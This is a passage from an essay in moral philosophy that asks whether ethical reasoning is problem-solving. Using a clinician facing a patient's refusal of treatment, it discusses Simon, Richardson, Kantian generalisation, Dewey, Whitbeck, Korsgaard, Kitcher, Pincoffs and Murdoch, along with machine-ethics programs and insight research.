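This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because Simon says that reasoning about facts also needs unproved premises. People have to accept some axioms and rules of inference without proof, and their observations depend on theory, since nobody could rely on a microscope without some theory of light. If the need for unproved premises showed that people cannot discover ends, it would also show that they cannot discover facts. Simon also has to claim that people can check their factual premises by observation and have no similar check on their values.

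In his early work, Simon took this claim from logical positivism, the view that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or could be confirmed by experience. Spender reports that Simon called himself a logical positivist and cited A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic*, in which Ayer denied that value judgements can be true or false. Simon later preferred to call himself a "logical empiricist", but in 1983 he still referred readers to Ayer for the argument about "is" and "ought".

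### Where a program would get its weights

Suppose a patient has refused treatment, and the clinician rates three options from 0 to 10 for how well each serves the patient's health and self-determination.

| Option | Health | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal now | 2 | 10 |
| Explain the treatment once more, then accept the answer | 5 | 8 |
| Keep pressing until the patient gives in | 9 | 2 |

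If health has weight $w$ and self-determination has weight $1 - w$, the three totals are $10 - 8w$, $8 - 3w$ and $2 + 7w$. A program can find the best option for any weight. Accepting the refusal scores highest if $w$ is below 0.4, explaining again if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and pressing if it is above 0.6. These ranges are useful because they show, for example, that clinicians with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 agree about what to do. New facts can also change the result. If the patient is found to be only mildly ill, the health scores will move closer together. But nothing in the calculation supports one value of $w$ over another.

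A programmer could have the program search for the weight as well, but that search would need its own goal test. Picking the weight that best matches what experienced clinicians do assumes that clinicians ought to act as they do. Picking the one that leaves the fewest patients with regrets a year later makes avoiding regret the end. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object on similar grounds to machines that learn their values from human behaviour. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users and soon repeated the racist language some of them had used. That people behave in some way doesn't show that they ought to. A rule that machines should share our values, whatever those are, would supply the missing premise, but someone would then have to justify the rule.

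The standard theory of rational choice leaves the same thing out. In subjective expected utility theory, a decision-maker scores each possible future by how good it would be and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Simon admired the theory but pointed out that anyone who has these scores has already settled how to compare one value with another. He and three colleagues used it to plan production in factories, where the scores were costs, such as the cost of holding stock or losing an order. Managers can estimate those costs from a factory's accounts, but a clinician has no accounts that show how bad it would be to override a patient.

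Simon also doubted that people have a complete set of such numbers in mind. Someone thinking of buying a car remembers pleasant journeys and forgets the pleasure of having friends to dinner, so the values that come to mind depend on the decision. Similarly, a clinician who has just lost a patient may give health more weight than they would a month later, and a perfect record of both weightings would not show which was right.

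### Making an end more specific

According to the philosopher Henry Richardson, the clinician may not need a weight. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), he argues that people can reason about final ends, which they pursue for their own sake, by specifying them. Specifying an end means adding detail about what it requires, of whom, when and by what means. "Protect the patient's health" might become "protect the patient's health by means the patient would accept when fully informed". Whatever satisfies the detailed version also satisfies the vague one, but the detailed version no longer conflicts with respecting the patient's informed decision. The clinician should explain the treatment again if the patient has misunderstood it, and otherwise accept the refusal.

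The detailed end is a more definite account of what the clinician was aiming at, not a means to the vague end in the way that an antibiotic is a means to health. The clinician can pursue the detailed end for its own sake. So if "reason finds only means" implies that reasoning never produces a new final end, Richardson has a good counterexample.

However, the clinician could remove the conflict by specifying the other end instead, as "respect the patient's decisions unless they would be fatal". This is equally definite, but it leads to the opposite decision about a patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic. Richardson answers that the better specification is the one that fits best with the person's other ends and convictions, so that they support and explain one another. He therefore rejects Hume's picture of a chain in which each end depends on a further one until reasons run out.

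To do so, he has to assume that this mutual support is a reason to think the ends are good. Simon's example of *Mein Kampf* shows why someone might doubt this. A person who cares only about the welfare of one nation could specify that end until everything fitted together, and never find a reason to consider anyone else's welfare.

### Testing a plan by generalising it

Kim and colleagues want a limit on action that applies whatever other ends a person has. They accept that no "ought" follows from "is" alone, and they take their main principles from the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who based morality on consistency in reasoning. They argue that if certain reasons justify my action, I must accept that they justify the same action for anyone to whom they apply. So I must be able to believe rationally that everyone could act on my reasons while those reasons still held for me.

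They illustrate this generalisation principle with a person who steals a watch from a display in a shop. The test has four steps:

1. State the plan along with its reasons. Let $C_1(a)$ mean that agent $a$ would like an item on display, $C_2(a)$ that $a$ can get away with stealing it, and $A(a)$ that $a$ steals it. The plan is $(C_1(a) \land C_2(a)) \Rightarrow_a A(a)$, where the arrow means that $a$ takes the reasons to justify the action. The plan refers to an item, because it makes no difference to the thief's justification that the item is a watch.
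2. Suppose that everyone has this plan: $\forall x\,\big((C_1(x) \land C_2(x)) \Rightarrow_x A(x)\big)$.
3. Ask whether $a$ could rationally believe that this is possible while $a$'s own reasons still hold and $a$ still steals. With $P$ for "it is physically possible that" and $\Diamond_a$ for "$a$ can rationally believe that", the condition is

$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big((C_1(x) \land C_2(x)) \Rightarrow_x A(x)\big) \land C_1(a) \land C_2(a) \land A(a)\Big)$$

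4. Check the facts. If everyone stole whenever they could get away with it, shops would install security and $a$ could no longer get away with it. $C_2(a)$ would then be false, so the condition fails and the plan is unethical.

Only the last step uses observation. A researcher could ask shop owners how they would react to widespread theft, but their answers matter only because of the principle.

The same test rules out a clinician's plan to understate a drug's side effects whenever this would get a patient to agree to a beneficial treatment, however much weight the clinician gives to health. If all clinicians did this, patients would stop believing them, and understating the side effects would no longer work. Pressing the patient openly seems to pass the test, since persistence could still wear patients down even if every clinician used it.

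Kim and colleagues add a principle of respect for autonomy, which forbids plans that conflict with another person's ethical plans unless that person has given informed consent. The principle allows some force. If someone plans to cross a road when no cars are coming, and has not noticed a car, pulling them back does not conflict with their plan. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that whether coercion violates autonomy can depend on how we formulate the plans, and this causes problems in medicine. In one of MedEthEx's training cases, a man refuses a drug because of false rumours. If his plan is to refuse the drug if it is dangerous, and it is safe, then forcing it on him is like pulling him out of the road. If his plan is to take no drug that he has not agreed to, forcing it on him violates his autonomy. The agreed answer was to accept his refusal, which fits the second description, but the logic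 does not determine which description to use.

The generalisation test does show that some plans are inconsistent, whatever the planner wants. What it rejects, though, is a combination of reasons and an action, not an end. The thief can go on wanting the watch and save up for it. The test also assumes that reasons apply to everyone alike, and Kim and colleagues say openly that they do not try to defend their principles. If this assumption is part of what it means to reason at all, then reasoning has some moral limits built in, and Simon was wrong to compare it to a hired gun. A follower of Hume will reply that the assumption is one more value that somebody has to accept. (The philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to answer this by deriving moral requirements from what it is to act.)

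### If there are facts about what is worth pursuing

Moral realists think there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone believes or wants. They can accept nearly all of Simon's argument, including the claim that a conclusion about ends needs a premise about ends. They deny only that people must postulate the starting premises. Some of these premises may be true, and people may be able to know them.

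Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he does not care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, and he is good at getting what he wants. On Hume's account he makes no mistake, yet his preference seems plainly irrational. If it is, people can recognise at least one defect in an end that does not come from false beliefs or a poor choice of means.

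If realism is true, there might be a correct weight for health against self-determination, or a correct range, and the clinician could be wrong about it, as with a dose. The goal test would then be something the clinician could try to discover. Some realists, such as Richard Boyd, think that people learn moral facts much as scientists learn about nature, by adjusting theories and judgements to each other in light of experience. If they are right, finding out what is worth pursuing would be an ill-structured problem of the kind Simon thought a machine with a large memory could handle.

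But even if a correct weight exists, people may be unable to find it. In science, an unexpected instrument reading can overturn a favourite theory. Realists need something that can do the same in ethics, and the obvious candidate is a firm judgement about a case, such as the judgement that the man who ignores Tuesdays is irrational. People agree less about the cases the clinician has to judge. When five ethicists answered GenEth's test questions, they disagreed most about the patient's refusal.

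### Goals that emerge from the search

Simon came to doubt that people usually have final goals before they begin. In the second edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1981), he compared designing without final goals to oil painting, where each new patch of colour changes the pattern and suggests new aims to the painter. Chua (2015), in *Design Without Final Goals*, reads him as welcoming a design's unintended consequences because the designer can adopt them as new final goals. Simon applied the idea to a whole life in his autobiography. He wrote that our goals "do not guide the search so much as emerge from it" (quoted in McCorduck, *Herbert Simon*). In his only short story, a man moves through a castle, unable to return to any room he has left, and develops preferences in food and paintings as he goes. The American philosopher John Dewey had also claimed that people revise their ends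 during inquiry.

Here Simon softens his view in one respect, since he no longer assumes that the ends are set before the search starts. The revised view describes some clinical work well. A clinician may learn in a second conversation that the patient wants above all to be clear-headed at a daughter's wedding, and that may become the aim of the treatment.

The idea that goals can emerge during a search does not weaken Simon's claim that reason cannot justify our goals. He gave the lectures behind *Reason in Human Affairs* in 1982, a year after the passage on painting, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two ideas. Explaining how a goal emerged does not show whether it is worth having. A clinician who persuades several reluctant patients may come to enjoy winning and begin to pursue it for its own sake. That goal also emerged from the search, and the clinician would need some other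 value to see what is wrong with it.

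## The view that ethics solves practical problems through inquiry

Herbert Simon allowed that goals can emerge during a search, but he did not think people could determine by reasoning whether those goals were good. John Dewey had argued some sixty years earlier, in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), that they could. He held that people find out what to aim at by working through the situation that made them stop and think. Dewey and the philosophers who share his approach agree that ethical questions are problems, but they deny that the options and the goal are given in advance, leaving only the search.

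On Dewey's account, people act mostly from habit and begin to deliberate when something blocks them. If a clinician recommends a treatment and the patient agrees, neither needs to deliberate much. If the patient refuses, the clinician's habit of treating illness conflicts with the habit of respecting patients' decisions. Dewey says that a person in this position has too many preferences, not too few. The person then tries out each course of action in imagination, which he calls a "dramatic rehearsal". The clinician might imagine pressing the patient, picture the patient's face hardening, and feel reluctant to go on. Imagining the conversation does no harm, and the clinician can reconsider before saying something that can't be taken back. Deliberation ends when the person imagines a course of action that brings the competing preferences together.

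Dewey called deliberation "a search for a way to act, not for a final terminus". The farmer with the wolf, the goat and the cabbage knows from the start what would count as success, but Dewey's deliberator may change the aim along the way. He thought people deliberate irrationally to the extent that they hold an end so rigidly that they foresee only the consequences that favour it, and rationally to the extent that they remake their old aims and come to care about new ones. Newell and Simon measured intelligence by success at stated ends, which makes it hard to credit a solver for changing the end.

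Dewey also rejected the idea, built into the program Jeremy, that moral judgement means adding up pleasures and pains. *Ethics reconstructed*, a chapter on his moral philosophy, describes a 1930 lecture in which he named three factors in moral life that often conflict: the ends that individuals pursue, the demands of living in a community, and what people approve of in one another. He thought the main ethical theories each took one factor and tried to derive the others from it. A citizen whose country is fighting a war that her religion forbids has two real duties, and Dewey doubted that any single principle could show that one of them wasn't real.

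On this view, principles are still useful as heuristics, which in LaFollette's *Pragmatic Ethics* means that they pick out features of a situation people should consider. Newell and Simon's heuristics narrow a search, whereas LaFollette's mainly keep people from overlooking something. He thinks people notice these features mostly out of habit. In his example, Susan sees a man trip and reaches down to help him, while her colleague Robin walks past and may not even have seen him. In Newell and Simon's terms, Susan and Robin represent the situation differently before either begins to search.

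### A change of question

In his *Logic* (1938), Dewey distinguished an unsettled situation from a problem. A situation can be unsettled before anyone has said what is wrong with it. It becomes a problem when someone starts to inquire and states what is wrong. Someone who states it badly may spend the whole inquiry on the wrong question.

Suppose a woman with failing kidneys refuses dialysis, without which she will probably die within months. Her clinician is uneasy and at first asks whether to accept her decision or try to change her mind. The clinician imagines persuading her, only for her to stop coming after two hospital visits. The clinician then imagines accepting her decision, and the woman's daughter asking afterwards why her mother refused. The clinician realises that they would have no answer, because they have been preparing arguments without knowing the woman's reasons.

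So the clinician instead asks the patient what she is afraid of. She says that her brother had dialysis in the same hospital and died there among strangers, attached to the machine. Her refusal now seems to reflect a wish not to die as he did more than a judgment about dialysis. The clinician can then ask how she might spend the time she has without facing such a death. Some of the answers were not part of the original choice, such as dialysis at home, a month's trial that she can end whenever she likes, or care that relieves her symptoms without dialysis.

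The clinician's aim has changed along with the options. At first it was to get the woman to start dialysis, but now it is to help her live at home without dread. A few good months without dialysis might serve that aim better than two years with it. In *Understanding Dewey's Ethics*, Bredo (2000) explains that Dewey treated an end as a kind of means, because people use it to guide an action to its conclusion. He also points out that an inquiry like this one ends in a hypothesis that may be wrong. If she tries dialysis at home and dreads every session, the plan has failed, however carefully the clinician reasoned.

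MedEthEx, the program for patients' refusals, could count her fear only as a lower score for autonomy. In Dewey's kind of inquiry, the fear is information about what an acceptable treatment has to avoid. MedEthEx was never meant to look for new treatments, so this isn't a failure on its own terms, but it shows how much depends on the question a reasoner starts with.

Followers of Hume will ask how facts about the woman can show what anyone ought to do. Dewey agreed that nobody can deduce an "ought" from facts alone, but he thought that people infer one from evidence all the time and then test it by acting on it. *Ethics reconstructed* illustrates his view by comparing "You ought not to steal" with advice not to plant beans outdoors in a New England winter. Frost is a good reason for the advice, but only for someone who wants beans. Dewey thought that people can test their wants too, because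 they often find on reflection that what they prize does not deserve it. The clinician who has come to enjoy winning can notice that patients agree in the consulting room and then throw the tablets away. Simon could accept this example, but unlike Dewey he thought that some values are fundamental and cannot be criticized in this way.

Dewey is less clear about what it takes to settle a situation. The clinician could also end the unease by transferring the woman to a colleague. Dewey would not count this as settling the situation, because he wanted people to change the situation itself, not just their feelings about it. A reasonable decision, he says, does justice to each of the competing claims. But two careful people may disagree about whether a decision does this.

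### Several acceptable answers

Engineers have a similar difficulty, since a client's requirements rarely single out one design. In *Ethics in Engineering Practice and Research* (1998), the philosopher Caroline Whitbeck argued that moral problems are like design problems. According to *The Moral Designer* (van Amerongen, 2004), she objected to presenting a moral problem as a multiple-choice question with a fixed list of options and only one right answer. Two designs may have different advantages without either being better overall, but some designs are plainly unacceptable.

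This fits the woman's case well. A month's trial at home and care without dialysis may both be acceptable. It is not acceptable to frighten her into hospital treatment or to write down her refusal without asking about it. The clinician can see this without knowing exactly how much health should count against self-determination. In Simon's terms, the clinician is satisficing, because they have several requirements to meet rather than one total to maximise.

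In one of Whitbeck's examples, a rural road junction has a few fatal accidents, an urban one has many minor accidents, and there is only enough money to improve one of them. A philosopher might treat this as a choice between preventing a few deaths and preventing many minor accidents. Whitbeck would first find out more, because changing the urban junction will hardly help if drunk drivers cause most of the accidents there. She would also look for options that nobody had listed, such as putting cheaper signs at both junctions. She advises working on several solutions at once in case one fails.

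Van Amerongen replies that the cheaper signs avoid the dilemma without showing how to balance minor accidents against fatal ones. She is right, and the dilemma returns as soon as someone has to decide how much to spend at each junction. Still, an option that does fairly well at preventing both kinds of accident is worth finding, and someone who considered only the original options would have missed it.

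Her other complaint, that Whitbeck gives no criterion for a good solution, is harder to answer. Whitbeck takes her requirements largely from professional codes and established practice. But she also thinks that the principle of informed consent, which she dates to around 1940, is arguably better than the standards before it. An appeal to established practice cannot explain why, because in 1930 those earlier standards were the established practice.

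### What "justice" names

Christine Korsgaard, whose attempt to derive morality from what it is to act came up earlier, offers an account of where such criteria come from. *Realism and Constructivism in Twentieth Century Moral Philosophy* (Korsgaard 2008, first published in 2003) contrasts two views of what moral concepts are for. Realists think they describe something, while constructivists think a normative concept, such as "right" or "just", refers "schematically to the solution to a practical problem". For example, people who live and work together have to divide the benefits and burdens, and "justice" names whatever solves this problem, without specifying what the solution is. John Rawls proposed following the principles that people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

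If Korsgaard is right, people can look for justice without yet knowing what it consists in, much as a chess player can look for a checkmate without knowing which moves lead to it. Her view also allows for moral truth. In a passage from *The Sources of Normativity* quoted by Philosophy News, she writes that if we sometimes solve these problems, there will be normative truths, meaning statements that use the concepts correctly. Shah (2012), in *Metaethics and Its Discontents*, quotes her as granting that realism is true in a way, but only as the beginning of moral philosophy, since the solution still has to be found.

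However, a chess player can check for mate by looking at the board, whereas nobody can yet apply "whatever solves the problem of distribution" as a test. A king could end every dispute about who gets what by decree, but Rawls would not count this as a solution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains, he thought that nobody has privileged access to moral truth and that everyone has equal standing in reasoning about what to do. His description of the problem therefore already includes a good deal of ethics. A king who did not grant his subjects equal standing would describe the problem differently, and his decree might solve it perfectly as he described it. Korsgaard hopes to show that anyone who acts for reasons, including the king, must accept moral requirements. Her derivations of her principles would have to convince him, so FitzPatrick (2005)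 examines them closely in *The practical turn in ethical theory*.

### A remedy for failures of altruism

In *Précis of The Ethical Project*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2012) looks for the original problem in human prehistory. He starts from what he calls psychological altruism. An animal has this capacity if it adjusts its wishes, feelings and intentions to those it perceives in another, and not in the hope of a later reward. Chimpanzees and bonobos have enough of it to live in groups, but not to do so smoothly. They often ignore one another's wishes, fights break out, and they spend a lot of time grooming one another to restore the peace.

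Kitcher thinks that our ancestors lived in much the same way until they learned to stop themselves from doing things that would cause trouble. They then worked out rules together, and he suggests that the earliest rules required people to share and forbade them to start violence. On this account, ethics is a social technology whose original function was to remedy altruism failures, in which one member of a group ignores another's obvious wishes. Kitcher admits that there is too little evidence to show that it happened this way. He claims only that it could have, which is enough to answer anyone who thinks that ethics must have begun with a divine revelation or a special insight into value.

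Kitcher compares ethics to transport. People wanted to travel further and faster, so they built vehicles, which then created a need for roads, signals and rules of the road. Engineers make progress by solving the problems they have, and they don't need to know what a perfect transport system would look like. Kitcher thinks moral progress is similar, and he defines a moral statement as true if people would adopt the corresponding rule in making progress and would then keep it through all further progress. The most likely examples are vague, such as the statement that it is right to tell the truth.

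The comparison also accounts for some hard cases. Ethics has acquired functions that conflict, just as making cars faster can make roads less safe. Rules about sharing led to a division of labour, which gave people new skills and ambitions, and ethics came to serve these as well. But helping the most talented to flourish can mean neglecting everyone else. Kitcher calls this a functional conflict and accepts that some such conflicts may never have a single resolution.

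### Who decides what the problem is

If moral progress is better problem-solving, it matters who defines the problem. Slaveholders in the American South wanted to stop enslaved people from escaping to the free states, and in 1850 Congress passed a stricter Fugitive Slave Act to help them recover those who did. If slaveholders define the problem, then a law that returned more people to slavery was moral progress.

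Kitcher discusses slavery at length and draws the opposite conclusion. His main example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to write a contract for the sale of a woman. Woolman wrote it and felt "afflicted in his mind". Kitcher finds nothing in Woolman's journal like the moment when Röntgen saw a screen glow and discovered X-rays. Other people drew up such contracts without any unease, and Woolman could not tell from the feeling alone that he was right and they were wrong. He talked it over with friends, argued with defenders of slavery, and only gradually became sure. In Kitcher's terms, Woolman had seen that selling people might be an altruism failure. His contemporaries denied this, but he started a conversation that eventually changed many minds. Kitcher calls the conversation flawed because the slaves had no part in it.

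This suggests an answer to the slaveholder, which is that a solution has to satisfy everyone it affects. Kitcher turned the idea into a method in *Moral Progress* (2021). Kellogg (2022), in the review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists its eleven principles, and a few of them are enough for this case:

- A situation is problematic at first sight if any person or group resents the fact that the accepted moral framework permits it.
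- An ideal conversation about it represents the perspectives of all the stakeholders, relies on the best available information, and has participants who are "mutually engaged", which for Kitcher means that they adjust their own wishes in response to one another's.
- A proposal is a justified resolution only if such a conversation would endorse it.

The slaveholder can meet the first condition, since he resents that his neighbours feel free to shelter people who escape. So his complaint can start an inquiry, just as a slave's can. But people would never endorse a stricter law for returning escapees to slavery in a conversation that included the escapees and in which everyone responded to everyone else's wishes. To cover people who have been taught not to complain, Kitcher also says that societies should periodically review the restrictions they place on what some groups may hope to become,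 even when nobody objects.

That answer is good if the slaveholder accepts that everyone affected should take part, but he does not. Kitcher appeals to history: he thinks the first ethical rules grew out of discussions that included the whole band, and he wants to extend that approach to all human beings. But those discussions did not include neighboring bands, so the history supports including everyone only if we have already decided who belongs to the group. Simon reached the same point with *Mein Kampf*, where the argument depended on whom Hitler counted as "we".

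The original function can also be read in two ways. Buchanan, whose book with Dan Brock supplied some of MedEthEx's agreed answers, describes the starting problem as altruism failures that were common and did serious social harm. If the function of ethics is to prevent that harm, a slaveholding society can do so by force, with patrols and harsh punishments, for as long as the force works. If its function is to remedy altruism failures whether or not they cause trouble, then the slaves' wishes count even if they are powerless. Kitcher needs the second reading, but the first explains why early humans would have begun to make rules. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) dispute the history itself, proposing that ethics arose as a set of solutions to other problems, which people had to solve long before the date Kitcher gives.

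Kitcher has another reply that does not depend on prehistory. He argues that anyone who proposes to ignore a class of people should also offer a method for carrying on ethical discussion and a way of drawing the line between those who count and those who don't. He thinks both are very hard to find. Slaveholders drew such lines, but they defended them with claims about race and scripture that do not survive scrutiny. The argument is therefore strong against actual slaveholders, but weaker against someone who makes no false claims and simply does not care about the people on the other side of the line. Kitcher freely acknowledges that he can offer such a person only a proposal, because he thinks there are no experts in ethics and that is all philosophers can offer.

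Some critics doubt that conversation contributed much to moral progress. One of the commentators in *Moral Progress* writes that the history of moral progress has largely been one of power, which the dominant used and the dominated eventually seized. Kellogg points out that nobody invited the suffragists to converse. When Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St. Louis in 1872, officials refused, and the Supreme Court sided with them. But this objection concerns how people bring about moral change. Kitcher can agree that the change took a struggle and still hold that it was progress because an inclusive conversation would have endorsed it.

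Kellogg himself thinks both sides neglect Dewey's insight that conflict can change people's habits and the terms of the debate. He gives the example of Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor who helped patients to die and was imprisoned after a homicide conviction in 1999. The two sides at his trial argued over whether a death was suicide or homicide. Kellogg credits the prison sentence with opening the debate to other considerations, and many places have since permitted assisted death under special conditions. As with the woman who refused dialysis, people made progress once they changed the question, but here it took a trial and many years of argument.

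Including everyone also leaves open how much each person's view should count. The woman's decision affects her daughter, who may want her to have dialysis no matter what. If everyone affected had an equal say, her relatives could outvote her about her own body. Kitcher asks for everyone's endorsement rather than a majority's, but he expects that people's wishes will sometimes still conflict after everyone has listened. Each participant then needs what he calls a scheme of balancing to combine everyone's reactions, and their reactions to those reactions, into an overall judgement. Such a scheme needs a source, as does the clinician's weight for health, and Kitcher's last resort is for people to state their schemes openly and discuss them.

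### Whether a program could conduct the inquiry

A computer can work on a problem whose goal changes. GenEth's list of duties grows as it is given new cases, and Simon expected programs to revise their own problem spaces. Chess programs do something like dramatic rehearsal when they work out where moves would lead before making one, and *Ethics reconstructed* notes that cognitive scientists now speak of "mental simulation". With information about enough patients, a program might predict that the woman would agree and then stop coming. It might also find that its predictions depended on information it lacked, and ask her what she was afraid of.

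Dewey's rehearsals involve feeling, because the things people imagine attract or repel them. He thought that good reasoning needs more emotions, not fewer. Sympathy makes a patient's fear matter to the clinician, while curiosity, caution and respect for other people's freedom keep the sympathy from turning into "meddling interference". If feeling is essential to deliberation, a program without feelings would only model deliberation. It could still produce a good plan if it predicted people's feelings accurately enough.

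Bredo warns against treating ethics as an "answer machine" for generating correct behaviour. He was writing about how to read Dewey, not about computers, and his warning applies equally to a human adviser who hands down answers. On Dewey's view, people have to try out any answer, whether it comes from a person or a program. A program could learn from the results, as a clinician does, so this requirement alone does not rule out ethical reasoning by a computer.

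The harder question is whether a solution needs the agreement of the people it affects. Their agreement might matter only as evidence that the solution suits them. In that case, a program that could reliably predict whether the woman would accept dialysis at home would make it unnecessary to ask her. But her agreement might also be part of what makes the plan acceptable. Even if a program predicted with 99 per cent confidence that she would say yes, and she would in fact have agreed, most people would think it wrong to begin treatment without asking her, because a prediction of consent does not give anyone permission. A program could work out the plan, explain it and ask for her consent, but only she could give it. A clinician working without a computer would need her consent too.

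Kitcher's position is less clear, because his standard is what people would endorse in an ideal conversation, not what they endorse in a real one. He recommends holding discussions as close to the ideal as possible, to check whether people would agree. But his ideal conversation includes every human being, even those not yet born. Nobody can ask the unborn what they think, so somebody has to estimate what they would say, and Kitcher gives no reason why a program could not help.

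## The view that ethical thought is mostly not problem-solving

Dewey thought that people deliberate when their habits fail. The rest of the time they act from habit, and several philosophers have argued that most of ethics happens then. A clinician may struggle over a patient's refusal once a month, but listens, interrupts and breaks bad news every day. Most of these philosophers accept that people sometimes try to solve ethical problems, and deny only that this is most of ethics. Enactive theorists go further and deny that thinking itself is problem-solving.

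### Who finds a case perplexing

In *Quandary ethics*, Edmund Pincoffs (1971) complained that the moral philosophers of his time all took their subject to be "problems", meaning situations in which it is hard to know what to do. They thought their job was to help a person in such a situation find rational grounds for a decision, usually in rules or the principles behind them. Pincoffs preferred the approach of Aristotle and other ancient philosophers, who asked what sort of character a person should have and how to bring people up to have it.

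He pointed out that whether a situation is perplexing depends on who faces it. If a rich patient offers money to jump a waiting list, an honest clinician has nothing to decide, but a greedy one may be torn. When a patient refuses treatment, a callous clinician may record the refusal and go home, while a kinder one would worry all evening. Character also affects which situations a person meets. Patients tell a clinician they trust about their fears at the first appointment, so that clinician may seldom face the flat refusal that begins every case in MedEthEx.

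Pincoffs also doubted that the right answer for one person must be right for everyone in the same position, because people set standards for themselves. He thought that philosophers who concentrate on quandaries reduce good character to conscientiousness, the virtue of trying hard to do the right thing. A conscientious clinician can still be cold, humourless or mean.

The psychologist Chuck Huff found some support for this view among people with outstanding ethical records in computing. In *What Does Knowledge Have to do with Ethics?*, he describes their careers as built over many years around particular aims, such as helping disabled people or reforming privacy law, rather than as mainly a series of ethical decisions. Huff uses this to question software that has users list everyone a decision affects and then compare the options. But he and his colleagues picked these people because others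 already admired them, and evidence about how admirable people spend their time doesn't settle how they should decide when they face a hard choice.

In *On Pincoffs's Conception of Ethics*, Louden (1994) argues against eight of Pincoffs's claims, including the claim that modern philosophers abandoned an ancient concern with virtue without good reason. Both ancient and modern texts support Louden. Aristotle asks whether a man ransomed from bandits should ransom his rescuer or his own father. Cicero asks whether a merchant bringing grain to a starving city may keep quiet about the other grain ships coming. Kant, whom people often accuse of caring only about rules, devoted the second half of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) to virtue.

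A defender of problem-solving can also say that avoiding quandaries takes thought. *Philosophy in the Clinical Setting* gives a related example of a doctor who has to choose between two patients, a rapist and an alcoholic priest, and finds a practical way to avoid choosing. Philosophers find this annoying, but *Philosophy in the Clinical Setting* sides with the doctor, since people can usually change a real situation. Working out how to change it is a design problem of the kind Whitbeck described. A clinician can similarly work out how to earn patients' trust. However, few people deliberately choose to become honest. They mostly acquire honesty in childhood, before they can deliberate about it. So Pincoffs shows that problem-solving covers only part of ethics, but he gives no reason to think that the quandaries people do have aren't problems.

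### A mother-in-law looks again

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that people could be morally active when they had nothing to decide. In her essay "The Idea of Perfection", quoted in Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law*, a mother, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, pert and "tiresomely juvenile". M always behaves beautifully towards D and hides her opinion. Murdoch adds that we may suppose D has emigrated or died, so that M's thoughts cannot affect how she treats D.

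M tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look at D again instead of settling into a grievance. Over time she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified.

Murdoch was arguing against philosophers who thought morality consisted of choices and outward acts. On their view it is hard to say what M has done, because she has chosen no action and her behaviour has not changed. Murdoch thought M had still done something good by attending to D justly and lovingly. According to *Iris Murdoch*, a study of her moral and political thought, Murdoch identified goodness with the ability to see people without distortion from one's fears, expectations or wishes about them.

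This kind of attention affects choices too, since people choose among the possibilities they can see. Murdoch thought that by the time someone has to choose, most of the business of choosing is already over. Suppose a colleague's notes describe a patient as "difficult". A clinician who looks again may see that the patient is frightened and tired of being talked over. If the patient later refuses treatment, the clinician will approach the conversation differently. But on Murdoch's view the clinician has already done something worthwhile, even if they never meet again.

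### Changing the representation

The obvious reply is that M has found a better representation, and cognitive scientists regard this as part of problem-solving. In *In Search of Insight* (1990), Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied it with a puzzle about a chessboard that is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares. The question is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover what is left. Most people begin by imagining ways to lay the dominoes, and there are far too many to try. The following argument makes it unnecessary to try any of them:

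1. The board has 62 squares left, and 31 dominoes cover 62 squares, so the number of squares does not rule out a covering.
2. Adjacent squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white square.
3. Therefore 31 dominoes would cover 31 black squares and 31 white ones.
4. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and only 30 of the other.
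5. So no arrangement of the dominoes can cover it.

Kaplan and Simon gave people versions of the board with blank squares, coloured squares, or the words "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares. People did best with bread and butter, presumably because the words made them think of pairs. Kaplan and Simon concluded that a solver who is stuck starts to search a second space of ways to represent the problem. This search has its own heuristics, such as noticing what stays the same across failed attempts. Here, every failed attempt that leaves two squares uncovered leaves two of the same colour.

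People can find a clue without seeing its importance. *Emergent Nature of Cognitive System for Problem–Solving* (2009) reports that Kaplan and Simon's subjects took more than ten minutes to solve the puzzle after they first mentioned the crucial information. Similarly, M might have noticed years earlier that D was warm with the neighbours without changing her opinion of D. People may also still have a lot of searching to do after they find a new representation. In *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem*, researchers used a matchstick puzzle to test two kinds of hint on 168 people. One narrowed the search, and the other suggested a new way of seeing the puzzle. Neither hint helped much alone, but people who received both did considerably better.

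*Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?* argues that Kaplan and Simon's theory of a second space is unfalsifiable, and superfluous for studying how people solve problems. The worry is fair, because a theorist can describe any change of mind, after the fact, as a move from one representation to another.

An earlier program by Kaplan avoids some of this vagueness. In *AHA!*, Kaplan (1988) simulated people trying to fix a candle to a wall with matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle in it, but people often see the box only as a container for tacks. Kaplan's program is a network of units that stand for objects, uses and possible actions. Related units excite each other and competing ones inhibit each other. The program then proposes the most active action. If that action doesn't help, Kaplan suppresses it and lets the network settle again.

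He compared the program with an experiment in which people saw a picture of the objects. When every object had a label, everyone solved the problem, and the program reached a partial solution after four ideas. When nothing had a label, 85 per cent of people solved it, and the program needed ten ideas to reach a partial solution. When the only label was "tacks", with an arrow to the full box, 77 per cent solved it, and the program got stuck after eleven ideas. When Kaplan kept the program's original goal constantly active, it went back to an idea it had already rejected, much as Dewey would have expected of someone who clings to an end.

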